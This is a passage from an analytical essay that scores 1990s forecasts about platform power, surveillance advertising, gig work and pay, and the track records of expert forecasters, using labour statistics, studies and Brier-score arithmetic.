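Digital cash arrived with Bitcoin in 2009, well after May's original deadline. Bitcoin records every payment in a public ledger under an account number, which makes it less private than banknotes once someone links the number to a name. American investigators traced and seized about $3.6 billion of stolen bitcoin in 2022. Most people buy bitcoin through exchanges, which many countries require to check customers' identities. Criminals did benefit, and ransomware victims paid them more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2023. But states have kept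 their power to tax. Taxes in the mostly rich countries of the OECD averaged about 33% of national income in 2000 and about 34% in 2023.

### Two pictures of an advertising auction

Online advertising is a good case for comparing Agre's idea of capture with the older idea of a secret central watcher. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), which covered sites in ten countries, found that advertising trackers posed the greatest privacy risk because they were so common and connected so often.

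When someone opens a web page with advertising space, software sends a request for bids to an exchange. The request usually describes the page, the device and the person's rough location, and includes an identification number. The exchange passes it to many possible buyers, whose computers have a fraction of a second to bid. Every one of these buyers receives the data, though only the winner shows an advertisement. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that these auctions broadcast data about the average American 747 times a day, and that Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data in the United States.

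Agre's idea of capture explains well how this system was built. The requests follow a published industry standard whose fixed fields and categories work like his "grammar" of permitted actions. Publishers rebuild their pages to supply the information the standard requires. Companies also find new uses for the records, as Agre expected. In December 2024 the FTC accused a data broker, Mobilewalla, of collecting people's locations from auctions it had not won and selling them for other purposes.

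The older picture fits what visitors experience, because they do nothing differently and hardly any of them know that an auction took place. It also fits part of the outcome, because although thousands of companies hold some of the data, Google sees far more than most, and a government agency can buy from several brokers and combine the results. Spreading records among many companies therefore gives people little protection from a single powerful record-keeper.

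### Agre's readers and Zuboff's

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argued that Google discovered a new source of profit in the early 2000s. It used the data left over from running its services to predict what people would click on, and used those predictions to sell advertising. Zuboff argued that competition then pushed companies to influence people's behaviour, because this was the surest way to predict it.

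Some media scholars who prefer Agre's account object to the word "surveillance" because it suggests someone watching people from a central point. Computers, they argue, record activities in many places at once and change those activities in the process. The objection applies more to the title of Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* than to its argument. Zuboff rejected the comparison with Big Brother, coined "Big Other" for a network of devices with no single ruler, and made intervention in people's behaviour central to her theory.

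They disagree more about causes. Zuboff explains well why an advertising company would want so much data, but her theory is less useful for explaining a public library or a tax office, which keep detailed records without selling predictions. Agre's theory covers both, but gives less reason to expect that a few advertising companies would collect the most data. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in 2020 that Zuboff had accepted the industry's boasts about its powers of persuasion, and that the companies' real power came from monopoly.

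### How well can data steer people?

Doctorow's objection can be tested. Shen and colleagues cite research in which disabling cookies cut publishers' revenue by more than half, but advertisers may pay more for personal data than its effect on buyers justifies. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues measured that effect more directly in experiments on Meta's advertising. When Meta could not use data from outside its own services to choose an audience, the typical cost of winning an extra customer rose by about a third. The outside data therefore helps advertisers find likely buyers, but much of the advertising works without it.

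The evidence that advertisers can exploit people's personalities is weaker. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to a person's personality produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. In their first experiment, however, 390 of the about 3.1 million people who saw the advertisements bought something, or one in 8,000. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than chance, decided who saw each version, so the groups may have differed from the start.

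Studies of political campaigns found similar results. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in 2020, among two million voters in five states. Eight months of advertisements had no detectable effect on average turnout. In 2010, in an experiment that Zuboff discusses, Facebook showed 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. The researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, although it raised each recipient's chance of voting by less than half a percentage point.

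Critics who said companies could control individuals overstated the case. But even a tiny effect can be profitable, or decide a close election, when one company can apply it to millions of people. Surveillance can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. For example, a government can buy location data and use it to find someone.

### Eight forecasts scored

The most debatable verdict is the miss for May. He forecast a sharp fall in governments' power to tax and watch people, but they have kept their power to tax and found other ways to watch people. Someone who looked only at intercepted messages could give him a partial hit, because encryption has made their content much harder to read.

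| No. | Forecast | Forecaster | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5 | National barriers to online information soon fail, including China's | Barlow | Miss | China's filter has lasted for decades while its trade grew |
| L6 | Governments cannot enforce territorial law online, and users' own rules replace it | Johnson and Post | Miss | Platforms identify users' countries and obey national laws, though conflicts between those laws remain |
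| L7 | Users can leave easily, so operators gain no state-like power | Johnson and Post | Miss | People can lose years of data and contacts with an account, and companies judge their own cases |
| L8 | Encryption and digital cash sharply reduce states' power to tax and watch people | May | Miss | Encryption protects messages in transit, but tax revenue held up and agencies obtain data from companies |
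| C5 | Records of everyday transactions allow constant surveillance, and people become politically cautious | Winner | Partial hit | Companies and agencies combine the records, but evidence of caution is limited |
| A1 | Organisations redesign activities so that computers can record them, and many bodies hold the records | Agre | Hit | Hundreds of organisations can follow a typical person, though Google sees far more than most |
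| A5 | Businesses and governments rebuild the net so that they can identify and regulate its users | Lessig | Hit | Businesses built the identification first and governments then used it, though for advertising more than for payment |
| A8 | Companies collect, combine and sell records of what people search for and read | Lynch | Partial hit | The market developed as he described, but it became large only after the 1990s |

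## What happened to work?

Users' unpaid activity became a large source of profit, as Terranova forecast. Companies now also use software to closely manage millions of people who find work through apps. But most people did not become freelancers. The share of Americans who work mainly as independent contractors has barely changed since 1995.

### What users' contributions earn

Facebook, YouTube and Reddit mostly sell advertising beside material that their users supply. This counts against Besser's forecast that the network would resemble broadcast television. Facebook took in roughly $225 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023 and paid most of those users nothing.

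Reddit also relies on volunteers to enforce its rules. Hanlin Li and colleagues estimated from moderation logs that these volunteers worked at least 466 hours a day in total in 2020. Paying people $20 an hour to do the same work would have cost Reddit about $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of its 2019 revenue. Reddit could lose far more than that if nobody moderated it.

Some platforms pay creators. YouTube gives them 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos once their channel has enough subscribers and viewing time to join its partner programme. Since late 2020, its terms have allowed it to show advertisements on videos from channels outside the programme without paying their creators.

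Payments to creators are very unequal. Leaked records from Twitch, Amazon's live video service, showed in 2021 that the top 1% of streamers received more than half of the money. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses American tax records that group creators with online tutors and some other professionals. Most people in this group took in less than $5,000 a year before expenses. The records leave out many people who earned less than $600, so the typical creator probably makes even less.

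Platforms now have a second way to make money from users' posts, which is to license them to AI developers. Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. The users who wrote the posts received none of this money.

Authors and publishers have done better. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful, and the remaining claim was about copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites, so the settlement doesn't set a general price for training data. The authors could sue because they owned the copyright and had not licensed it, whereas Reddit's users had given Reddit a broad licence when they signed up.

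### The AOL volunteers' case

AOL's volunteers came closest to a legal ruling on whether unpaid online activity is work. In May 1999, soon after the complaint to the Labor Department, two former volunteers sued the company for back wages. *InternetNews' AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages* reports that free accounts had been their only compensation. One of them, Brian Williams, had organised a strike in 1996 when AOL announced it would start charging volunteers $5 a month for access. He said AOL then dismissed him to keep him quiet.

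The volunteers argued that AOL had treated them as employees. *Aol Case*, notes from the Harvard course Technologies of Politics and Control, lists some of their evidence, including three months of training, timecards for each shift and a minimum of four hours a week.

The Labor Department closed its inquiry in 2001 without reaching a conclusion. AOL ended the volunteer programme in 2005 and eventually settled the lawsuit for $15 million. A court approved the settlement in 2010. Divided equally among just the 15,000 volunteers of early 1999, the money would have come to $1,000 each before legal fees. Because AOL settled, no court decided whether the volunteers were employees.

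Most users have a much weaker claim than AOL's volunteers did. Posting holiday photographs for friends involves no shifts, training or quota, and few people would call it labour. Users also receive a service in return. In the experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American wanted the equivalent of $480 to $600 a year to give up Facebook, more than twice what Facebook earned from each user.

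This is a good reply to the claim that all posting is exploitation. It is a weaker defence of how the money is divided, because much of what people value on Facebook is other people's posts. Terranova's score does not change, because her forecast did not depend on all posting being exploitation.

### Did most people become freelancers?

Malone, Laubacher and Pink expected independent work to replace much permanent employment. The best long-run test is an American household survey that began in 1995, before most people had used the web. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024).

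| Type of work, as a share of all employed people | February 1995 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| On-call workers | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Temporary agency workers | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Workers provided by contract firms | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Contingent jobs, which workers do not expect to last | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The first four groups together rose from 9.9% to 10.2% of workers. Contingent jobs overlap with those groups, so the last row cannot be added to the total.

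The survey probably misses some independent work. The comparison covers only people's main jobs, and the Bureau changed some of the questions slightly in 2023. Some contractors also describe themselves as employees. When interviewers ask follow-up questions, the share of independent contractors nearly doubles, to about 15%, though that is still far from a majority. The Bureau is now testing questions about app-based work over four weeks instead of one. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes a trial in which 213 people had done such work in the previous week and another 30 had done it only earlier in the month.

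Tax records capture more side jobs and lead to a similar conclusion. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022) report in *Is Gig Work Changing the Labor Market?* that about 12% of the American workforce did some contract work in 2018. Excluding platform driving, which was usually a second source of income, the share of workers whose main job was contract work had stayed fairly constant.

Platform work grew quickly during the pandemic. Garin and colleagues counted about 1.9 million American platform workers in 2019 and 5.8 million in 2023, mostly in transport and delivery. Some of that increase may come from how companies report payments. Delivery companies generally reported anyone who earned at least $600, while some ride-hailing companies reported only drivers who took in more than $20,000, so a driver who switched to delivery could appear in the records for the first time.

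The new platform workers only loosely resembled Pink's confident free agents. More people entered platform work from industries where unemployment claims had been high, which suggests that many needed to replace lost income. Other kinds of freelancing declined and were still 11.5% below their 2018 level in 2023.

Worldwide estimates are much less certain. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) put the number of online gig workers at between 154 million and 435 million. This counts only people who do the work itself online, so it excludes drivers and couriers. Casilli points out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023) that the estimate includes both freelancing and micro-tasks, such as labelling a picture for a few cents.

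The lower estimate came from registered accounts and website traffic, and left out China. The higher one came from an online survey in 17 countries. The World Bank put the two figures at 4.4% and 12.5% of the global labour force. Only 132.5 million people in the higher estimate were "main" gig workers, and someone could qualify as one by working 20 hours a week and earning just over a quarter of their income from gig work. The range is too wide to show a trend, but neither estimate supports the forecast that most people would work independently.

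Large companies also grew. American firms with at least 500 employees accounted for just under half of private-sector jobs in the mid-1990s and now account for about 54%. Amazon employs more than 1.5 million people, well above General Motors' peak employment. Kelly was therefore right in 1998 that networks might produce enormous employers as easily as a nation of freelancers.

### How Uber sets drivers' pay

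Unlike the e-lancers Malone and Laubacher had in mind, an Uber driver has no team to organise. Uber chooses which trips to offer the driver and sets both the passenger's price and the driver's pay.

When Uber launched in Britain, it charged by distance and time and kept 20% of each fare, later 25%. In early 2023 it began calculating the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. Its cut now varies from trip to trip, and the company stopped showing drivers what each passenger had paid. One driver learned from a passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

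Binns, Stein and colleagues studied the change in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), with help from Worker Info Exchange, a group that represents gig workers. European data protection law, which Britain kept after leaving the European Union, lets people request the records a company holds on them. Through such requests, 258 drivers obtained and shared data on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

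| Measure | Before variable pricing | After variable pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean cut | 25% | 25% |

The hourly figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, adjust for inflation and leave out costs such as fuel. Pay fell by about 14% when waiting counts as work but by only 3% when it does not, so most of the drop came from drivers spending more time waiting. Uber took a larger share of expensive trips, but its average cut stayed at 25% because it took very little on some trips and lost money on others. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

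The change also made drivers' experience less useful for a while. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on trips from 2022, and it was useless for predicting pay in 2023. But a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

The evidence that Uber began dividing fares differently is strong, because the change follows directly from the new pricing system. The evidence on why hourly pay fell is weaker. The drivers volunteered through a workers' rights group and may not represent Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, and the study could not separate the effects of pricing from those of other changes. Drivers also complained that Uber had recruited too many people, which could by itself explain the longer waits.

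Agre's idea of capture helps explain why waiting time matters so much. Uber's software divides a driver's day into waiting, driving to a passenger and carrying one, and the company pays only for the last two. A British employment tribunal decided that waiting could also count as working time, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 2021. Uber could have applied that decision using records it already kept, but it continued to pay only from when a driver accepts a trip.

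### Moderators and data labellers

Platforms also need people to do work that their users rarely see. Content moderators review posts that users or software have flagged, some showing violence or child abuse, and often have to decide within seconds whether to remove them. Many work for outside contractors. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 current and former American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

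Data labellers mark examples that AI systems learn from. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a safety filter. OpenAI had contracted to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour.

Kotaro Hara and colleagues found similarly low pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Across 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers, they calculated a median wage of about $2 an hour, counting time spent looking for tasks and doing work that clients rejected. Only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the American federal minimum wage. These figures date from 2018 or earlier, and AI companies have since begun paying doctors, lawyers and programmers far more for specialist work. Data labelling is therefore not always badly paid, but workers who are easy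 to replace have little power to refuse low pay.

### What platforms changed and what they inherited

Much insecure work is older than the commercial internet. Many American taxi drivers were already independent contractors who leased their cabs by the shift. Trade union membership fell from 20.1% of American employees in 1983 to 12.3% in 2009, the year Uber began. Platforms can't have caused these changes, though they may have made them harder to reverse.

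The biggest change platforms made was to lower the cost of managing people outside a company. An app can direct thousands of couriers, record every delivery and offer each courier a different price, with very few human supervisors. Ordinary employers have adopted similar tools. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, published in 2025, 90% of American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Some of these programs only track hours, so the survey does not show that most employers manage workers as closely as Uber does.

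Nobody in the four groups fully forecast app-managed work. If a critic had combined Agre's idea of capture with Winner's low-paid service jobs to forecast that networks would make work closely managed and insecure, that would have been a partial hit, because close management has spread widely but the share of Americans in jobs they do not expect to last has not risen since 1995.

Winner was too pessimistic about the kinds of jobs the economy would create. In 1983 about 23% of employed Americans were managers or professionals and 14% had service jobs. By 2023 the shares were about 43% and 16%, although the government changed its job categories in between. Schwartz and Leyden were too optimistic about pay. Median weekly earnings for full-time American workers rose by only about a fifth after inflation between 1997 and 2024, or less than 1% a year.

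### Why many workers still choose it

In a July 2023 survey, 80.3% of independent contractors preferred their arrangement and 8.3% wanted a traditional job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024). Those working full time earned a median of $949 a week, compared with $1,132 for full-time workers in traditional jobs, but some of this gap reflects differences in age and occupation. Fewer contingent workers preferred the job they had (40.8%), and 44.8% would have preferred a permanent one.

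These answers are weak evidence about Uber drivers, because independent contractors also include builders, estate agents and consultants. Keith Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They used Uber's records to study when people chose to drive, and estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have with less flexible hours. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but the hours drivers actually worked are good evidence of what drivers value.

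The American Enterprise Institute's *Understanding Nontraditional Work Arrangements and the Policy Landscape for Self-Employed Workers* (2023) uses this kind of preference to argue that governments should not reclassify such workers as employees. But flexibility and legal protection can coexist. Since 2021, Uber's British drivers have received holiday pay and a minimum wage for the time Uber counts as work, and they still choose their own hours.

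### New rules for platform work

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Bot Populi, an online publication, reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and fourteen others abstained, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

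The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries that ratify it to make platforms tell workers how automated systems affect them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of important decisions that harm them, and for a review if a platform withholds their pay or closes their account. Humans must have an appropriate part in this process.

Many of the treaty's protections cover platform workers whether or not they are employees, and OnLabor, a website on labour law, praises it for this. But countries have to guarantee the minimum wage, the protection that matters most for pay, only to workers in an employment relationship. For other workers, they only have to consider it. The treaty also does not settle whether time spent waiting counts as work. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind anyone before mid-2027.

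A 2024 European Union directive went further by requiring member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate control by the platform, unless the platform can prove otherwise. About 43 million people in the Union work through platforms (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, but all except four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). It is therefore too early to tell whether these rules will raise pay or reduce the amount of available work.

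### Seven forecasts scored

Gates's forecast is the hardest to judge. Large American stockbrokers stopped charging commission on most share trades in 2019, much as he would have expected. But YouTube keeps 45% of advertising revenue from ordinary videos, and Uber's median cut in Britain rose to 29%. Someone who cares mainly about platforms could reasonably say he was wrong.

| No. | Forecast | Forecaster | Verdict | Reasons |
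|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Online markets cut transaction costs, and competition keeps middlemen's fees low | Gates | Partial hit | Buying and selling became easier and some commissions vanished, but large platforms charge high fees |
| O4 | Open markets and technology bring growth of 4% to 6% that benefits everyone | Schwartz and Leyden | Miss | American growth averaged a little over 2%, and typical pay rose slowly |
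| O6 | Freelancers in temporary teams replace much of the permanent workforce | Malone and Laubacher, Pink | Miss | Most people still have an employer, and large firms increased their share of jobs |
| C2 | The network comes to resemble broadcast television | Besser | Miss | Users supply much of what people read and watch, though recommended videos have made viewing more passive |
| C6 | Most new jobs are low-paid service jobs | Winner | Miss | Service jobs grew, but managerial and professional jobs grew much more |
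| C7 | Skilled technical workers keep control because nobody can deskill or mechanise their work | Barbrook and Cameron | Miss | The claim held for about 25 years, but AI now writes a great deal of software |
| C8 | Commercial sites depend on users' unpaid work, and established companies take most of the profit | Terranova | Partial hit | The dependence is clear, but newer companies such as Google and Facebook took most of the profit |

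## Which ways of forecasting did better

Of the 25 forecasts with a verdict, four were hits, nine were partial hits and 12 were misses. All six of the cyber-libertarians' forecasts were misses, while none of the institutional analysts' were. But people with similar politics often reasoned quite differently, and anyone judging a new forecast needs to know which kinds of reasoning held up.

The forecasters used five main methods. Schwartz and Leyden extrapolated a trend when they expected technology and free trade to keep raising growth. Others derived their forecasts from one big idea. Barlow's was that governments cannot coerce people who have no bodies online, and Barbrook and Cameron's was that machines can only store or amplify human labour. Agre and Lessig reasoned from specific mechanisms and worked out step by step who would change what, and why. Besser and Sclove drew historical analogies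 with broadcast television and Wal-Mart. Gates, O'Reilly and Lynch relied heavily on insider knowledge from their own work in software, publishing and library computing.

| Main method | Forecasts | Hits | Partial hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One big idea | L1, L4, L5, C1, C7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Extrapolating a trend | O4, C6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Historical analogy | C2, C3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Specific mechanism | L6, L7, L8, O3, O5, O6, C5, C8, A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
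| Insider knowledge | O1, O8, A8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

There are too few forecasts to give a reliable success rate for any method. The insiders were at least partly right three times out of three, but a method that is at least partly right half the time will do that one time in eight. A method that works 30% of the time will miss five times in a row about one time in six. The forecasts are also not independent, since Agre made three of the 13 in the mechanism row and Johnson and Post made two.

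Selection bias is a bigger problem for this comparison than the small number of forecasts. People still read Agre and Lessig partly because they turned out to be right, and nobody has collected the mistaken mechanisms that now-forgotten scholars proposed in 1995. Seven of the 32 numbered forecasts also have no verdict, including Gilder's claim that the telephone and television industries would not survive the century.

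Hindsight bias can also affect the sorting. O'Reilly's argument about data could just as well count as a mechanism, which would leave the insiders without a hit. McChesney and Schiller explained how conglomerates could use their television channels and cash, so their miss could move to the mechanism row. The scoring rule favours people who gave a mechanism, because nobody can get a hit without one. That did not lower the big ideas' score, since all five got the direction wrong.

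### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist and political scientist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test and collected the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) traces the idea to 1984, when Tetlock sat on a committee on American-Soviet relations and heard renowned experts confidently contradict one another. He recruited 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years of experience. They came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and by 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*.

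Each question offered three possible outcomes. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the outcomes they rate at 7 out of 10 happen 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher ratings to outcomes that happen than to those that don't. Someone who always repeats the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all.

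The experts were overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. They also struggled to beat experts from other fields at forecasting in their own field, or to beat a simple projection of past rates of change. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complain in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that reviewers exaggerated these results, which did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

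Forecasters' style of thinking made more difference than their politics. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (2005), the first chapter of Tetlock's book, divides the experts into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing, and "foxes", who know many little things and tolerate contradictions. Foxes gave more realistic odds. Tetlock found hedgehogs among libertarians, socialists, extreme pessimists and extreme optimists, and says their confidence made them popular with the media. The five failed big ideas about the internet fit this pattern well, since three came from libertarians and two from critics.

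Simple projections of trends did well in Tetlock's study, but both extrapolations about the internet in the table failed. The likely reason for the difference is that Schwartz and Leyden did not project the past record. The American economy had grown by about 3% a year over the previous quarter of a century, and they forecast 4% to 6%. If they had repeated the old figure, they would have come much closer to the actual result of a little over 2%.

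Most of Tetlock's questions looked no more than five years ahead, but forecasts about platform power often took 20 years to resolve. In side studies in 1988 and 1997, he also asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. They also chose subjects that change slowly, so the results are weak evidence that anyone can foresee who will own a new industry 25 years ahead.

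If an event has the same probability *f* every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. If a dominant company had a 5% chance of losing its position each year, its chance of losing it within 16 years would be 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. Google has kept about 90% of the search market since 2010, but even at those odds it would have had about a 44% chance of lasting this long. Its survival alone is therefore weaker evidence against the libertarians than it looks. The case against them depends more on dominant companies having also kept their positions in phones and online retail.

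### Luu's futurists

The software engineer Dan Luu scored people who forecast technology for a living. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking favourites, and kept those who had made enough old predictions to check. All of them did badly. Luu had to choose accurate forecasters for comparison from memory, which he concedes could have introduced several biases.

| Forecaster | Known for | Luu's score |
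|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | Physicist and broadcaster | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor who expects progress to keep accelerating | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon | Business speaker, author of *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge | Programmer at Amazon and then Google | 50% |

Yegge made only nine predictions, in 2004, and most were about the next five to ten years, so his score is not directly comparable with Kaku's. Luu argues that the futurists did badly on short-range predictions too.

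Luu's examples show how extrapolation goes wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The real American figure was about 0.2 years. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he had not thought about what people would want extra lines for, so he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

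In 1994, "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" announced the death of bureaucracy. Alvin Toffler, one of its four named authors, had already predicted in 1970 that fluid "adhocracies" would replace bureaucracies some time between 1995 and 2020. Luu objects that technology has let many employers watch their staff more closely than ever.

Luu most admires the forecasting of Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft leaders of the early and mid-1990s, whose internal memos became public through the legal case against the company. They expected the browser to become a more important platform than any operating system, including Windows, unless Microsoft prevented it. Luu could not score their accuracy as a percentage because they set no dates, but considers their general picture about as accurate as Yegge's and far more ambitious. Microsoft's leaders thought hard in private about who would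 own the next platform, a question Gates left out of *The Road Ahead*.

Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes. This seems to conflict with Tetlock's finding that expertise helped little. One explanation is that Yegge and Gates could see what customers and competitors were doing long before outsiders could, while a scholar of Soviet politics had no comparable source. But inside information is clearly not enough, since Steve Ballmer, a later chief executive of Microsoft, had access to information as good as Gates's and still said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. The Microsoft memos are also a selected example, because Luu remembered them for being right.

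### Karnofsky's novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a kinder conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb Research, a small consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

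Karnofsky and Luu disagree mainly about what to count. Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. If these count as wrong, Asimov's success rate falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, and would not have scored some of Arb's successes at all, such as a statement that something "may well" happen. This choice affects the internet forecasts just as much. Their success rate across 25 verdicts is 16% if partial hits count as wrong, 25% if they are left out, and 52% if they count as right.

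Karnofsky and Luu also had different aims. Karnofsky was answering people who dismiss all long-range forecasts, including his own about AI, so he only needed to show that thoughtful people are not hopeless at forecasting. Luu was looking for methods worth copying, and he accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding results up in favour of his conclusion. The near misses support that complaint, but even the lower percentages are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can foresee anything 30 years ahead.

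Arb and Luu both accept that a success rate means little unless the predictions were difficult. Arb rated difficulty from 1 to 5. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that no economic collapse would end growth.

Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture, a distinction that matters for platform power. The table leaves out the ambiguous cases.

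| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about its economic or cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted technology better than its social effects. *Futurism's Track Record*, a short online essay, reports the same impression from reading many old predictions, that futurists have been fairly good at judging what is technically possible but poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences or which products will sell. Gilder, for example, correctly predicted that ordinary households would be able to broadcast video, but wrongly expected this to leave the network without a centre.

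Neither Luu's work nor Karnofsky's can show which forecasting method works best. Luu chose the successful forecasters because they had succeeded, and the novelists Karnofsky studied gave hardly any reasons for their predictions, so nobody can sort those predictions by method.

### What experts expected of 2020

Elon University and the Pew Research Center gave large groups of experts pairs of scenarios for 2020 and asked them to choose one from each pair. Vogels and colleagues later compared some of the choices with what happened.

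| Year asked | Scenario for 2020 | Chose it | Chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Using the internet has enhanced human intelligence, and people make better choices | 81% | 16% |
| 2009–10 | Online cooperation has made governments, businesses and other institutions much more efficient and responsive | 72% | 26% |
| 2011 | Technology firms must follow norms that protect citizens from their own governments, or pay a price in other markets | 51% | 34% |

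The scenario about intelligence cannot be scored because it combines intelligence with good choices and gives no way to measure either. Vogels and colleagues found mixed evidence on institutions. Governments had become more responsive in most countries by 2019, but most Americans doubted that their own representatives had. They also concluded that neither scenario about technology firms had come true. Some companies helped governments censor critics, while others gave those critics somewhere to speak.

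In 2007–08, 56% of the experts rejected the idea that the internet would make people much more tolerant by 2020. But the scenarios about intelligence encouraged people to argue about knowledge and overlook feelings. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued publicly that the internet would make people smarter, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion.

If 51% is treated as a probability, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. The score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all of a person's forecasts, where *p* is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

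Squaring the error heavily penalizes false confidence. Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, as Tetlock's experts typically did. The average score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% every time. If the same expert said 70%, the average would fall to 0.21.

The protective norms in the third scenario did not develop, so *o* is 0. If the experts had given the scenario a 51% chance, they would have scored 0.51², or 0.26, slightly worse than a coin toss. But 51% is the share of experts who picked it, and says nothing about how sure they were. Imagine 100 experts, 51 of whom picked the scenario:

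| Those 51 gave it | The other 49 gave it | Average probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 35.5% | 0.13 |
| 95% | 45% | 70.5% | 0.50 |

Both groups would have produced the same survey result, even though one did much better than a coin toss and the other much worse. Telling them apart requires asking each expert for a probability. Hardly any of the 25 internet forecasts included one, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them either.

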